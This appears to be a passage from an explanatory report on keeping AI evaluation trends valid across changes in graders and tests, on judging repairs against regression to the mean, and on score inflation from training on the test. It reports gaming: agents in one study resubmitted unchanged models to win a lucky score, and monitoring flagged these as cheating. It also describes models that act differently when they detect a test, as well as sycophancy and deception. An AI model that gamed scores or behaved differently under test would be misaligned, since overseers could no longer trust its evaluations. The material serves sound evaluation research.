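METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This has little effect on the slope. If the correction grew steadily from zero to 20% over two years, it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93.

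The test's upper limit is a bigger problem. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. Entering that result as exactly 16 hours would make growth appear to slow even if it had continued at the same rate, so the trend model should include it as a lower bound.

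## How can scores stay comparable when the test or the grader changes?

A trend across model versions means little unless the versions are measured the same way in every round. But evaluators replace graders, rewrite prompts and retire tests that have become too easy. Each change can introduce a systematic shift in the scores that averaging doesn't remove.

Suppose an unchanged model takes the running example's test twice (40 behaviours, 100 prompts each), and a new grader in the second round raises the measured failure rate by 3 points on every behaviour. The average change has a standard error of 0.9 points, so the evaluator would find a significant deterioration. Using 400 prompts per behaviour would halve the standard error but leave the 3-point rise, making the false result look more certain.

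Corrections for regression to the mean don't remove the shift either, because they adjust for noise in the first score. Suppose the old grader made no mistakes, while the new one fails 5% of the acceptable answers and passes 15% of the bad ones. If p is a behaviour's true failure rate, the new grader will report

0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.85 × p = 5% + 0.8p

A rate of 10% becomes 13%, and a rate of 30% becomes 29%. Even with the right reliability, Blomqvist's correction would give a slope of −0.2, as if the behaviours were converging.

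### New graders

Evaluators often replace an AI grader when a newer version comes out. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. They had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals from machine learning conferences. The table gives the score shifts, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, for a small set of anchor proposals and for a wider pool.

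| Grader upgrade | Anchor proposals | Wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter (not significant) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 SD stricter | 0.73 SD stricter |

The averages don't show two worse problems. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 SD lower than its predecessor did and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher, so subtracting a constant would give both groups wrong scores. Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93% of the pool the same score, and no adjustment can recover the lost differences between those proposals. Rephrasing the prompt restored part of the spread, and on a different task the same grader could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

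A newer grader isn't necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 graders of increasing size, and successive MiniMax releases, on four sets of judgements. Only the step from the 1.7-billion-parameter to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave a robust gain.

Human graders change too, as they did between the two phases of Ford and colleagues' study of harmful answers.

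### Prompts, agent software and providers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, reports that changes to the rest of the test setup affect scores by different amounts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures, a range that could be due to chance. Changing the agent software, which gives a model its tools and instructions, matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, it changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15%.

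Epoch considers the largest source of error to be faults at the companies that host models. Some hosts rejected requests that came too quickly, and others cut answers short. Amazon's service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. In this comparison, Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing in its published results.

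These faults affect new models more than established ones, because hosts fix them over time. So the newest version in a panel may score too low, and a later retest would show an improvement that did not come from the model.

Mixing results from different evaluators causes similar problems. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Using Anthropic's figure for one version and Epoch's for the next could add a false drop of 10 points to a trend. Epoch has since found that developers' scores on this test match independent runs.

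### Rankings that move without any change in the models

If a change in the test moved every model's score equally, the models' ranking would stay the same. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, checked how often rankings reverse. They stored the predictions of systems that extract relations between people, places and other entities from documents, then rescored those predictions after changing one thing at a time: the answer key, the scoring formula or the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction. They measured how much worse each system did on relations that span several sentences than on relations within one sentence.

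The order of two systems reversed in 13 of 57 comparisons. Ten reversals came from replacing each system's own threshold with a fixed one, three from the revised answer key, and none from the scoring formula. Lu and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance but treat this count as exploratory.

The count probably overstates the risk in ordinary comparisons. The fixed threshold lowered the accuracy of one group of systems by 47 to 61 points, and only one of the ten published papers that could be classified used such a threshold. A more realistic test used 45 systems for TACRED, an older collection of relation extraction tasks. When Lu and colleagues replaced the TACRED answer key with a corrected one, 88 of the 990 pairs of systems changed order. Many of those 88 pairs had been almost tied.

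When a new answer key changes two models' scores, the models must keep their order if the original gap between them is larger than the sizes of the two changes added together. For example, if the models score 70% and 64%, and the new key moves their scores by 2 and 3 points, the order can't change because the 6-point gap is larger than the 5-point total. An evaluator who has stored the models' answers can measure both changes before adopting the new key.

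### Strict and loose scoring

Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT versions also shows that a scoring rule can determine whether a model seems to have become worse. IFBench, their test of how well models follow exact instructions, has a strict checker and a loose one, which applies the same checks after standardising the answer's surface formatting.

| Version | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|
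| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 69.7% |

The strict score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the loose score fell by 0.04 points. GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at producing the exact format but otherwise performed about the same. The strict score matters to a company whose software reads the answers, but the loose score matters more to a person reading them.

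Switching scoring rules between rounds would distort the result, as with the code task in the GPT-4 study. At this upgrade, switching from strict to loose scoring would produce an apparent gain of 5.1 points, and switching from loose to strict would produce an apparent loss of 9.0 points. Since both checkers can score the same stored answers, evaluators can report both results for every version.

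### Refusals and sycophancy

Sometimes the scoring rule stays the same but captures only part of the behaviour. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy, in eight Gemini models from three generations. He gave them 350 prompts, with and without instructions to resist false claims, and collected 8,830 answers. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how sycophantic it was and, separately, for how far the model complied instead of refusing.

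Gemini 2.0 Flash had a mean severity of 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. The Gemini 2.5 models averaged 1.83, so a comparison of the first and last models would have missed a rise and a fall. (Flash and Pro are also different product lines, so the near-tie does not describe an ordinary upgrade.)

Many safety tests record only whether a model refused. In Keough's data, that verdict explained 29% of the variance in severity, and no formula based on the refusal scores could have explained more than 35%. For three other AI graders, tested on a sample of 1,200 answers, that upper limit ranged from 42% to 56%. Refusals are a poor guide to severity because many of the prompts ask for praise or agreement, not for anything harmful that a model could refuse. A model can decline to endorse a claim and still flatter the person who made it. Among answers with a severity of about 3, 94% counted as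 refusals, compared with 99.7% of those with a severity of about 1.

The refusal rate can therefore stay almost flat while sycophancy grows. If 20% of a model's answers moved from a severity of 1 to 3, its mean severity would rise by 0.4 points, the same increase as from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5. At the rates above, the refusal rate would fall by only about 1.2 percentage points.

The 35% limit applies to single answers, and averages may agree better. When users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities and the models had no extra instructions, the refusal rate fell from 72% to 43% and then rose to 63% over the three generations, which matches the rise and fall in severity. A large change in refusals is therefore useful evidence, but a flat trend is weak evidence that sycophancy stayed the same.

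Keough's trend may also reflect a change of grader. His software could switch to another Gemini model, and he did not record which one graded each answer. The main grader was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which had the lowest severity of the eight models tested. As a check, he had DeepSeek V3 grade some of the answers. In the one batch that covered all three generations, its scores were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points lower than the main grader's. A nearly constant difference cancels out when generations are compared, so the rise and fall are more credible than the severity values. Those values correlated only weakly (0.23) with ratings from Keough and four people he knew on 73 answers that had divided the AI grader.

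### Grading old and new answers together

The most direct remedy for a change of grader is to store every answer and have the new grader mark old and new answers together, in random order and without version labels. Each version has answered the running example's 4,000 prompts. Suppose the new grader fails every answer the old one would fail, plus 5% of the answers the old one would pass.

| Answers | Failure rate, old grader | Failure rate, new grader |
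|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| New version | 14.0% | 18.3% |

An evaluator who grades the old version's answers with the old grader and the new version's answers with the new grader sees a drop from 20.0% to 18.3%, or 1.7 points. Grading both versions' answers with the new grader shows a drop from 24.0% to 18.3%, or 5.7 points.

If the old answers no longer exist, both graders can mark the new version's answers for one round. Their results differ by 4.3 points, and subtracting this from 18.3% gives 14.0%, a drop of 6.0 points on the old grader's scale. The two methods give slightly different results because the new grader's extra strictness affects only answers the old one would pass, and the new version has more of those.

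### Anchor items

Regrading everything can be expensive, so evaluators often use *anchor items*, a fixed sample that they measure again whenever the test or grader changes. In the example, the evaluator could regrade a random 200 of the old version's answers. The graders disagree on 4% of them, so the estimated shift has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96/200), or 1.4 points. If each grader marked a different 200 answers, the standard error would be 4.1 points, because the two sets of answers could differ in difficulty.

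Each link's error adds to the uncertainty of a long trend. After four changes of grader, each linked by 200 anchors, the total shift has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Regrading a sample from the first round with the newest grader keeps these errors from accumulating.

The anchors must resemble the answers that the evaluator wants to adjust. In Zhang and Yang's results, the anchor proposals overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT's. They propose about 200 grading calls on anchors before adopting a new grader, followed by one of three actions:

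| Result on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|
| More than half of the scores are identical, or good and bad items score nearly the same | Do not use the new grader |
| The order of the items changes more than when the same grader scores them twice | Regrade everything, or keep the old grader |
| Only the general level of the scores has moved | Adjust the scores |

They chose the exact limits after seeing some of their data, then applied them to the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where the rule recommended an adjustment. The two graders disagreed about whether a proposal passed the cut-off in 33% of cases before the adjustment and 19% after it, so an adjustment that corrects the average can still leave many individual results wrong.

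Anchors can also show when a provider has changed a grader without announcing it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the current grader repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people had already rated. The answers and human ratings stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ratings must come from the grader. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

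If the product's scores and the anchor scores change at about the same time, Li's rule always attributes the change to the grader, so it could miss a real decline that coincides with a grader update. The usual alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation, is worse because it gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

### Linking tests through the Epoch Capabilities Index

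When the test changes, an evaluator can keep some old prompts in the new test or give some models both tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on models that were run on more than one benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index, which is the earlier item response model with a whole benchmark in the place of a single item:

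expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same progress looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

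Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 0.1. Model M has a capability of 140 and scores 73% on the old test, whose difficulty is 130. It scores 27% on the new test, which implies that the new test's difficulty is 150. Model N takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its capability is 150. N's raw score of 50% looks worse than M's 73% on the old test, but the formula predicts that N would score 88% on that test.

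In practice the slopes are also unknown, and Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The data determine only relative positions, because every expected score stays the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or if we double all the distances and halve all the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

All the other scores can change when Epoch adds data and refits the index. Suppose a third model, with a capability of 135, later scores 13% on the new test. That result alone would imply a difficulty of 154. If the new fit puts the difficulty at 152, Model N's capability also rises from 150 to 152, although nobody has retested it. A trend should therefore use scores from a single edition of the index, because a series copied from several editions would mix changes in the models with changes in the scale.

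The two fixed models' index scores have no uncertainty by definition, so errors in those models' benchmark results affect the other scores. If GPT-5's measured lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 5% too large, every other distance on the scale will be about 5% too small.

The method also depends on the quality of the links between benchmarks. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* describes a version of the index Anthropic built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect these to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The published scores in the public index also come from different test setups, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists making them comparable as future work.

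Even good links cannot put every kind of ability on one scale. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on science questions like those in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both groups, so this extended index estimates four skills instead of one. Similarly, if a new generation of models improved at mathematics but became worse at following instructions, its single score would depend on the choice of benchmarks.

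## Did a repair work, or would the bad score have improved anyway?

Developers usually repair the behaviours that scored worst and then test again. Suppose a developer repairs the worst quarter of the 40 behaviours in the running example, and their average failure rate falls from 28.1% to 21%. Regression to the mean alone should lower the average to about 25.0%, so about 3.2 points of the 7.1-point drop would probably have happened without any repair. The repair would account for the remaining 3.9 points or so.

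This estimate is imprecise. The average of the ten scores from the second evaluation has a standard error of 1.6 points around its expected value, so the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 0.8 to 7 points. Uncertainty about the reliability, λ, widens the interval further. With only 40 behaviours, an evaluator could easily estimate λ as 0.50 or 0.68 instead of 0.61, and the expected fall without a repair would then be 4.1 or 2.6 points.

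### Patients who improved without treatment

Health programmes often enrol the patients with the worst scores or the highest costs. In *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, Linden (2013) studied what happens to such patients without a programme, using members of a health plan who had coronary artery disease, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Depending on the disease, the most expensive fifth cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The average for the cheapest fifth rose from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000. A company that had enrolled the expensive patients could have claimed that it cut their costs by at least half. Linden adds that companies selling such programmes have long argued for evaluations without a control group.

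His worked example uses the control group of a health coaching study, 118 people who answered a questionnaire about their physical health twice, three months apart. Higher scores mean better health. People who first scored below 44.25 averaged 36.65 the first time and 44.93 the second, a gain of 8.28 points without coaching. The selection formula predicted a gain of 3.38 points. If a coached group had gained the same 8.28 points, an evaluator who subtracted the predicted 3.38 would have wrongly credited the coaching with the remaining 4.9.

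Linden attributes the gap to skewed scores, since the formula assumes a bell curve. But his published figures are also inconsistent. He reports 34 people in the low-scoring group and a standard deviation of 8.27 for all 118 people. If 34 of them average 16.5 points below the overall mean, the standard deviation must be at least 8.9. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and the prediction of 3.38 may be wrong too. The gain of 8.28 comes directly from the group's two averages, but its 95% interval is wide, from 4.35 to 12.21.

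### Designs that separate a repair from luck

The evaluator doesn't need the formula if it runs a second baseline. After choosing the ten worst behaviours, it tests the old version again on fresh prompts and ignores the scores that led to the choice. The new scores should average about 25.0%, and comparing them with the 21% after the repair gives the repair's effect directly. If the developer then repairs only those of the ten that still fail more than 24.3% of the time, it has selected on bad luck again, and their average should fall by about another 2 points even without a repair.

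If the old version is no longer available, the evaluator can use the split-sample method, choosing the behaviours by their scores on 50 of each behaviour's 100 prompts and taking the baseline from the other 50. The ten chosen behaviours should have an average failure rate of 29.6% on the prompts used to choose them and 24.2% on the others. Their true failure rates are slightly lower than those of behaviours chosen on all 100 prompts, because using fewer prompts makes the choice less accurate.

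Both designs can show that the behaviours improved, but not that the repair caused the improvement. A new version usually differs from the old one in other ways, any of which could have lowered the failure rates. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the repaired behaviours with equally bad ones that the developer left alone. For example, the developer could repair five of the ten at random. Bad luck raised both groups' first scores equally on average, so the five unrepaired behaviours should fall to about 25.0%, and any further fall in the five repaired ones is due to the repair.

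If releasing a product with known faults is unacceptable, the developer can run the experiment on test copies. It trains two copies of the new version, repairs five behaviours in one and the other five in the second, and compares each behaviour between the copies. The estimate is also more precise, because each behaviour serves as its own control. The developer can then repair all ten behaviours for release.

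However, one model's behaviours are less independent of each other than patients are. Training a model to stop flattering users may also change how often it invents sources. If the repair lowers the repaired behaviours by 4 points and the unrepaired ones by 1 point, the comparison will show an effect of only 3 points.

Linden also recommends the *regression discontinuity* design, which compares units just above and just below the cut-off for treatment. A behaviour that fails 25% of the time gets the repair and one that fails 24% does not. Without the repair, their expected second scores would differ by only 0.6 points. In the running example, only about four behaviours on each side lie within 2 points of the cut-off. The result also applies only to borderline behaviours, and a repair may work differently on the worst ones.

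| Design | Standard error of the effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the expected regression | 1.6 points or more | Depends on the formula and the reliability |
| Retest the old version on 100 fresh prompts per behaviour | 1.8 | Includes all other changes in the new version |
| Choose on 50 prompts, take the baseline from the other 50 | 2.2 | The same, with a less accurate choice |
| Repair five of the ten at random | 3.2 | Leaves faults in place, and the repair may affect them |
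| Repair five in each of two copies | 1.8 | Needs a second training run, and the repair may affect other behaviours |
| Compare behaviours within 2 points of the cut-off | 3.6 | Covers only borderline behaviours |

None of these designs would reliably detect an effect of 4 points, because doing so requires a standard error of about 1.4 points or less. The easiest remedy is to use more prompts. If both versions answer 400 fresh prompts for each of the ten behaviours, the standard error of the retest design falls to 0.9 points.

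### Repair decided only by the first score

If the developer repaired every behaviour above the cut-off and no others, the evaluator can use all 40 behaviours to estimate the repair's effect. The evaluator regresses the second score on the first score and on whether the developer repaired the behaviour. Noise in the first score does not bias this estimate, because the developer used that same score to decide what to repair. Noise does bias this kind of regression when it compares two developers whose long-run failure rates differ.

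Once the evaluator knows a behaviour's observed score, learning that the developer repaired it gives no further information about its true failure rate, because the developer also knew only the observed score. By contrast, if two behaviours from different developers both have an observed rate of 15%, the one from the developer with the higher average failure rate probably has the higher true rate.

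In the example, the 30 unrepaired behaviours average 17.3% in the first round and should rise to 18.4% in the second. The ten repaired ones go from 28.1% to 21%. The slope of the second score on the first is the reliability, 0.61, so

adjusted difference = (21 − 18.4) − 0.61 × (28.1 − 17.3) = −4.0 points

This agrees with the earlier estimate, apart from rounding. Correcting the slope for measurement error would raise it to 1 and give an estimate of 2.6 − 10.8 = −8.2 points, about twice the real effect. Linden mentions such a correction, which shrinks each first score towards its group's average before the regression. It may help when the groups have lasting differences, but it is a mistake when the observed score alone decided who was treated.

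The method depends heavily on the slope of the line fitted to the unrepaired behaviours. None of them has a first score as high as 28.1%, so the evaluator has to extend the line beyond the data and assume that the relationship is straight, with the same slope on both sides of the cut-off. With 30 behaviours, the slope has a standard error of about 0.2, and a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.61 would reduce the estimated effect from 4.0 to 2.8 points. If a few behaviours are truly far worse than the rest, the real relationship bends upwards, and a straight line attributes too much of their fall to regression rather than to the repair.

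Engineers must also have used only the rule to choose which behaviours to repair. If they repaired some because customers had complained, those behaviours probably have higher true failure rates than their scores suggest, and the regression will underestimate the repair's effect.

### Difference-in-differences and matching

Difference-in-differences also gives the wrong answer of −8.2 points, because it compares the groups' average changes. It assumes parallel trends and no treatment effect before the treatment starts (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022). A developer that had already begun the repair when it measured the baseline would violate the second assumption.

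Choosing behaviours by their scores violates the parallel-trends assumption. Without a repair, the worst ten behaviours should fall by 3.2 points and the other 30 should rise by 1.1. Difference-in-differences includes both changes in the estimated effect of the repair, so it would overstate the effect by 4.3 points on average, compared with 3.2 for a simple before-and-after comparison.

Researchers often try to make parallel trends more plausible by *matching*, or pairing each treated unit with a similar untreated one. *Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences When Parallel Trends is Violated* (Ge and Ham, 2025) describes this practice in management research. But when the groups have lasting differences, matching on a noisy baseline can make an effect appear where there is none.

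Daw and Hatfield (2018) demonstrated this with simulated data in which the treatment did nothing. When the treated and untreated groups started at different levels, the unmatched analysis correctly found no effect, but matching on the earlier level produced a false one. This bias was larger when the levels differed more and when scores were less correlated over time. When only the groups' earlier trends differed, the unmatched analysis was biased, and matching on levels or trends added no further bias.

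The false effect arises in the same way as the false difference between developers A and B, whose unchanged behaviours average 10% and 20%. If developer B adopts a training method that does nothing, matching the two developers' behaviours on their first scores makes the method seem to raise failures by the same 3.9 points. The false effect would fall to 1 point if the correlation between rounds rose from 0.61 to 0.9, and it would halve if the gap between the developers halved. Both reductions fit Daw and Hatfield's results.

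Their paper started a debate in the same journal. Andrew Ryan responded with *Well‐Balanced or too Matchy–Matchy?* (2018), and Daw and Hatfield answered him in *Matching in Difference‐in‐Differences* (2018). The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, explains the dispute by how units come to receive the treatment. Matching may help if falling below a performance score triggers it, but may do harm if the treated and untreated units come from different populations. The running example shows the same contrast when the repair has no effect:

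| Why these behaviours received the repair | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for the first score |
|---|---|---|
| They scored in the worst quarter | 4.2 points better | No effect |
| They belong to developer B, whose rates are lastingly higher | No effect | 3.9 points worse |

*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* explains that matching on past outcomes replaces the parallel trends assumption with the assumption that, among units with the same past outcomes, treated units do not differ systematically from untreated ones. Matching on earlier trends is also risky, according to The Incidental Economist, because an apparent trend may be partly chance and then reverse.

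Sometimes an evaluator doesn't know which method's assumptions hold. Park and Sasaki (2026) compare difference-in-differences, matching on past outcomes and a hybrid of the two. No method's assumptions imply another's. The paper gives conditions under which the hybrid's result lies between the other two, so that it has the smallest worst-case regret. With only one earlier round, the hybrid gives the same estimate as exact matching, because matched units already have equal first scores.

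Evaluators of AI models can often avoid choosing between the two methods by retesting the old version. If they measure change from the retest, luck in the first score no longer affects the result, and both methods correctly show no effect in both rows of the table. This still assumes that the true failure rates would have stayed the same without the repair.

### Repairs by automated researchers

AI agents can now design repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for small open models to mitigate ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Another edition of the paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A few months earlier, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton,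 2026) had reported lower failure rates from a similar system.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method received about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method scored zero unless it improved every one of three to five benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

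Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because researchers study them widely and deployed models could plausibly show them, not because of bad scores. But they did use scores to choose the model for each failure. They considered only models that scored between 5% and 90% on every safety benchmark, then took the one with the most room to improve. The baseline was the untrained model's measured score, and they do not describe a second baseline measurement for the main runs.

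Regression to the mean should therefore have exaggerated the gains, but probably not by much. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average, so if a model scores around 50%, its average over four of them has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Even if Chen and colleagues had chosen the lowest scorer among five equally good models, its score would have been only about 2 points too low on average, whereas closing 26% of a 50-point gap means a gain of 13 points. The untrained models also could not have recovered on their own, as patients can, because their weights were fixed. Rerunning them on fresh examples would have been an easy way to remove the remaining doubt.

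Choosing the best method probably introduced more bias than choosing the model. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, so its score is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Monitoring also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One of these resubmissions ranked among the top three methods for the failure it was meant to repair, but none became a reported method.

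The comparison with human researchers needs the same caution. On deception, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap in one run, while methods from six researchers closed 20% on average. This compares the best of more than 150 attempts with the average for six people. Anthropic describes the agents' best method as only 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans also could not test and revise their ideas.

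Tests that the agents could not see give better evidence that the repairs worked. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test examples, and Chen and colleagues also hid one further benchmark per failure from them entirely. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, which would happen about once in 1,000 attempts if the methods did nothing. Some hidden benchmarks were closer to the originals than others. The one for power seeking, for example, used different games from the same collection.

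Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the chosen methods' scores on them may be slightly too high. For a final test they used Petri, which had played no part in choosing the models or methods. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. In conversations of three turns, the deception score fell from 7.5 for the untrained model to 5.7 for the winning method, and the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. The 95% interval for the winning deception method extends only about 0.6 points either way, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement.

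In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The experiment used Petri audits both to guide the search and to score the best repair, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

The repairs may also have weakened the models' other abilities in ways the study's safeguards did not detect. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its confidence interval on a general ability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. In practice, a score had to drop by about 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the reported methods scored lower than the untrained models for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass on its own, but drops in all ten cases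 are hard to attribute to chance. The true losses may be slightly larger than the measured ones, because a method with a lucky IFEval score was more likely to pass.

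## What does a trend show once the measured behaviour has been trained?

After repairing a behaviour that a test measures, developers often keep the test, train later versions on similar tasks, and report the score with each release. If the failure rate then falls from version to version, the behaviour may have improved, or the models may only have become better at the test. To tell which, an evaluator needs a *held-out test*, made of items or formats that the developers did not use to train or choose the model.

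Training can lower a measured failure rate in four ways, which have different effects on held-out tests:

| What training does | Trained items | New items, same format | New items, new format | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the behaviour itself | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Practises the test format | Better | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Leaks the test items | Better | Little change | Little change | Little change |
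| Teaches the model to act differently when it detects a test | Better | Better | Better, if it still looks like a test | Little change |

Real training often combines several of these effects. All of them change the true score on the trained test, so extra runs, shrinkage and corrected slopes can't show which one lowered the failure rate.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and school tests

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about money supply targets, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics. According to *Campbell's law*, the more people use a number to make decisions, the more they are tempted to corrupt it, and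 the more it distorts the process it should monitor.

Schools provide some of the best evidence on the size of this effect. The education researcher Daniel Koretz compares gains on a test that has consequences for schools with gains on an *audit test*, which covers similar material but which teachers have no reason to prepare for. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade mathematics scores in Kentucky rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on the state's own test, which determined rewards and penalties for schools, but by less than 0.2 on a national test without such consequences. *Score inflation* is Koretz's term for a gain on the test that does not reflect a gain in learning. Some of the difference may have arisen because the two tests did not cover exactly the same material.

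Koretz also distinguishes several ways of preparing pupils for a test. Longer hours and better teaching should raise scores on both tests, while giving pupils the answers to one test raises scores only on that test. Focusing lessons on the tested topics, or coaching pupils in the test's question formats, can produce real learning, inflated scores or both. AI developers have equivalents of all these methods.

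### Practising the test format

Many developers add practice questions to a model's training data or choose the data mixture that gives better test scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. They argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading, though they don't consider it cheating, since the test items need not appear in the training data.

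They compared 56 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no separate training as chat assistants. Newer models usually also use more computing power, so they fitted

score = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

In the regression, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so its coefficient, θ, is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

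Their remedy, *train-before-test*, gives every model the same practice before testing it. For MMLU, they trained all 56 models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained much more from this practice than the newer ones, and the gaps almost disappeared:

| Test | Gap before practice | Gap after practice |
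|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On MMLU, the newer models were slightly behind after practice. Only the last two gaps remained statistically significant. MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers, while most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four answers per question, the gap after practice was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

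The researchers also recreated the effect by training some copies of the older models on the type of task being tested and leaving other copies unchanged. The trained copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further reduced each lead to 0.6 points.

Memorised test items are unlikely to explain most of the newer models' lead. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use *cloze* scoring, which counts the option the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question as its answer, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by 0.1 points on ARC Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag. The gaps of more than 11 points appeared only when the same questions were made multiple choice. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

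The evidence about mathematics is less clear, because practising 600,000 problems may teach mathematics as well as the format. Train-before-test removes any difference that the practice data can make up for, whether in familiarity or skill. The estimate for GSM8K is also imprecise. In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that causes other than practice gave the newer models a lead of 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so a real lead of 6 points would also fit the data. The comparison also holds computation constant, so it doesn't contradict the fact that larger models became more capable.

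### Which practice data?

Train-before-test assumes that every model gets enough practice. If more practice would still raise some models' scores, the models are not yet equally familiar with the task. Scores also depend on the choice of training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small Qwen mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points across the datasets.

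They propose a version that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. It has two stages:

1. Train the model on a single question with a known answer, so that it learns the format.
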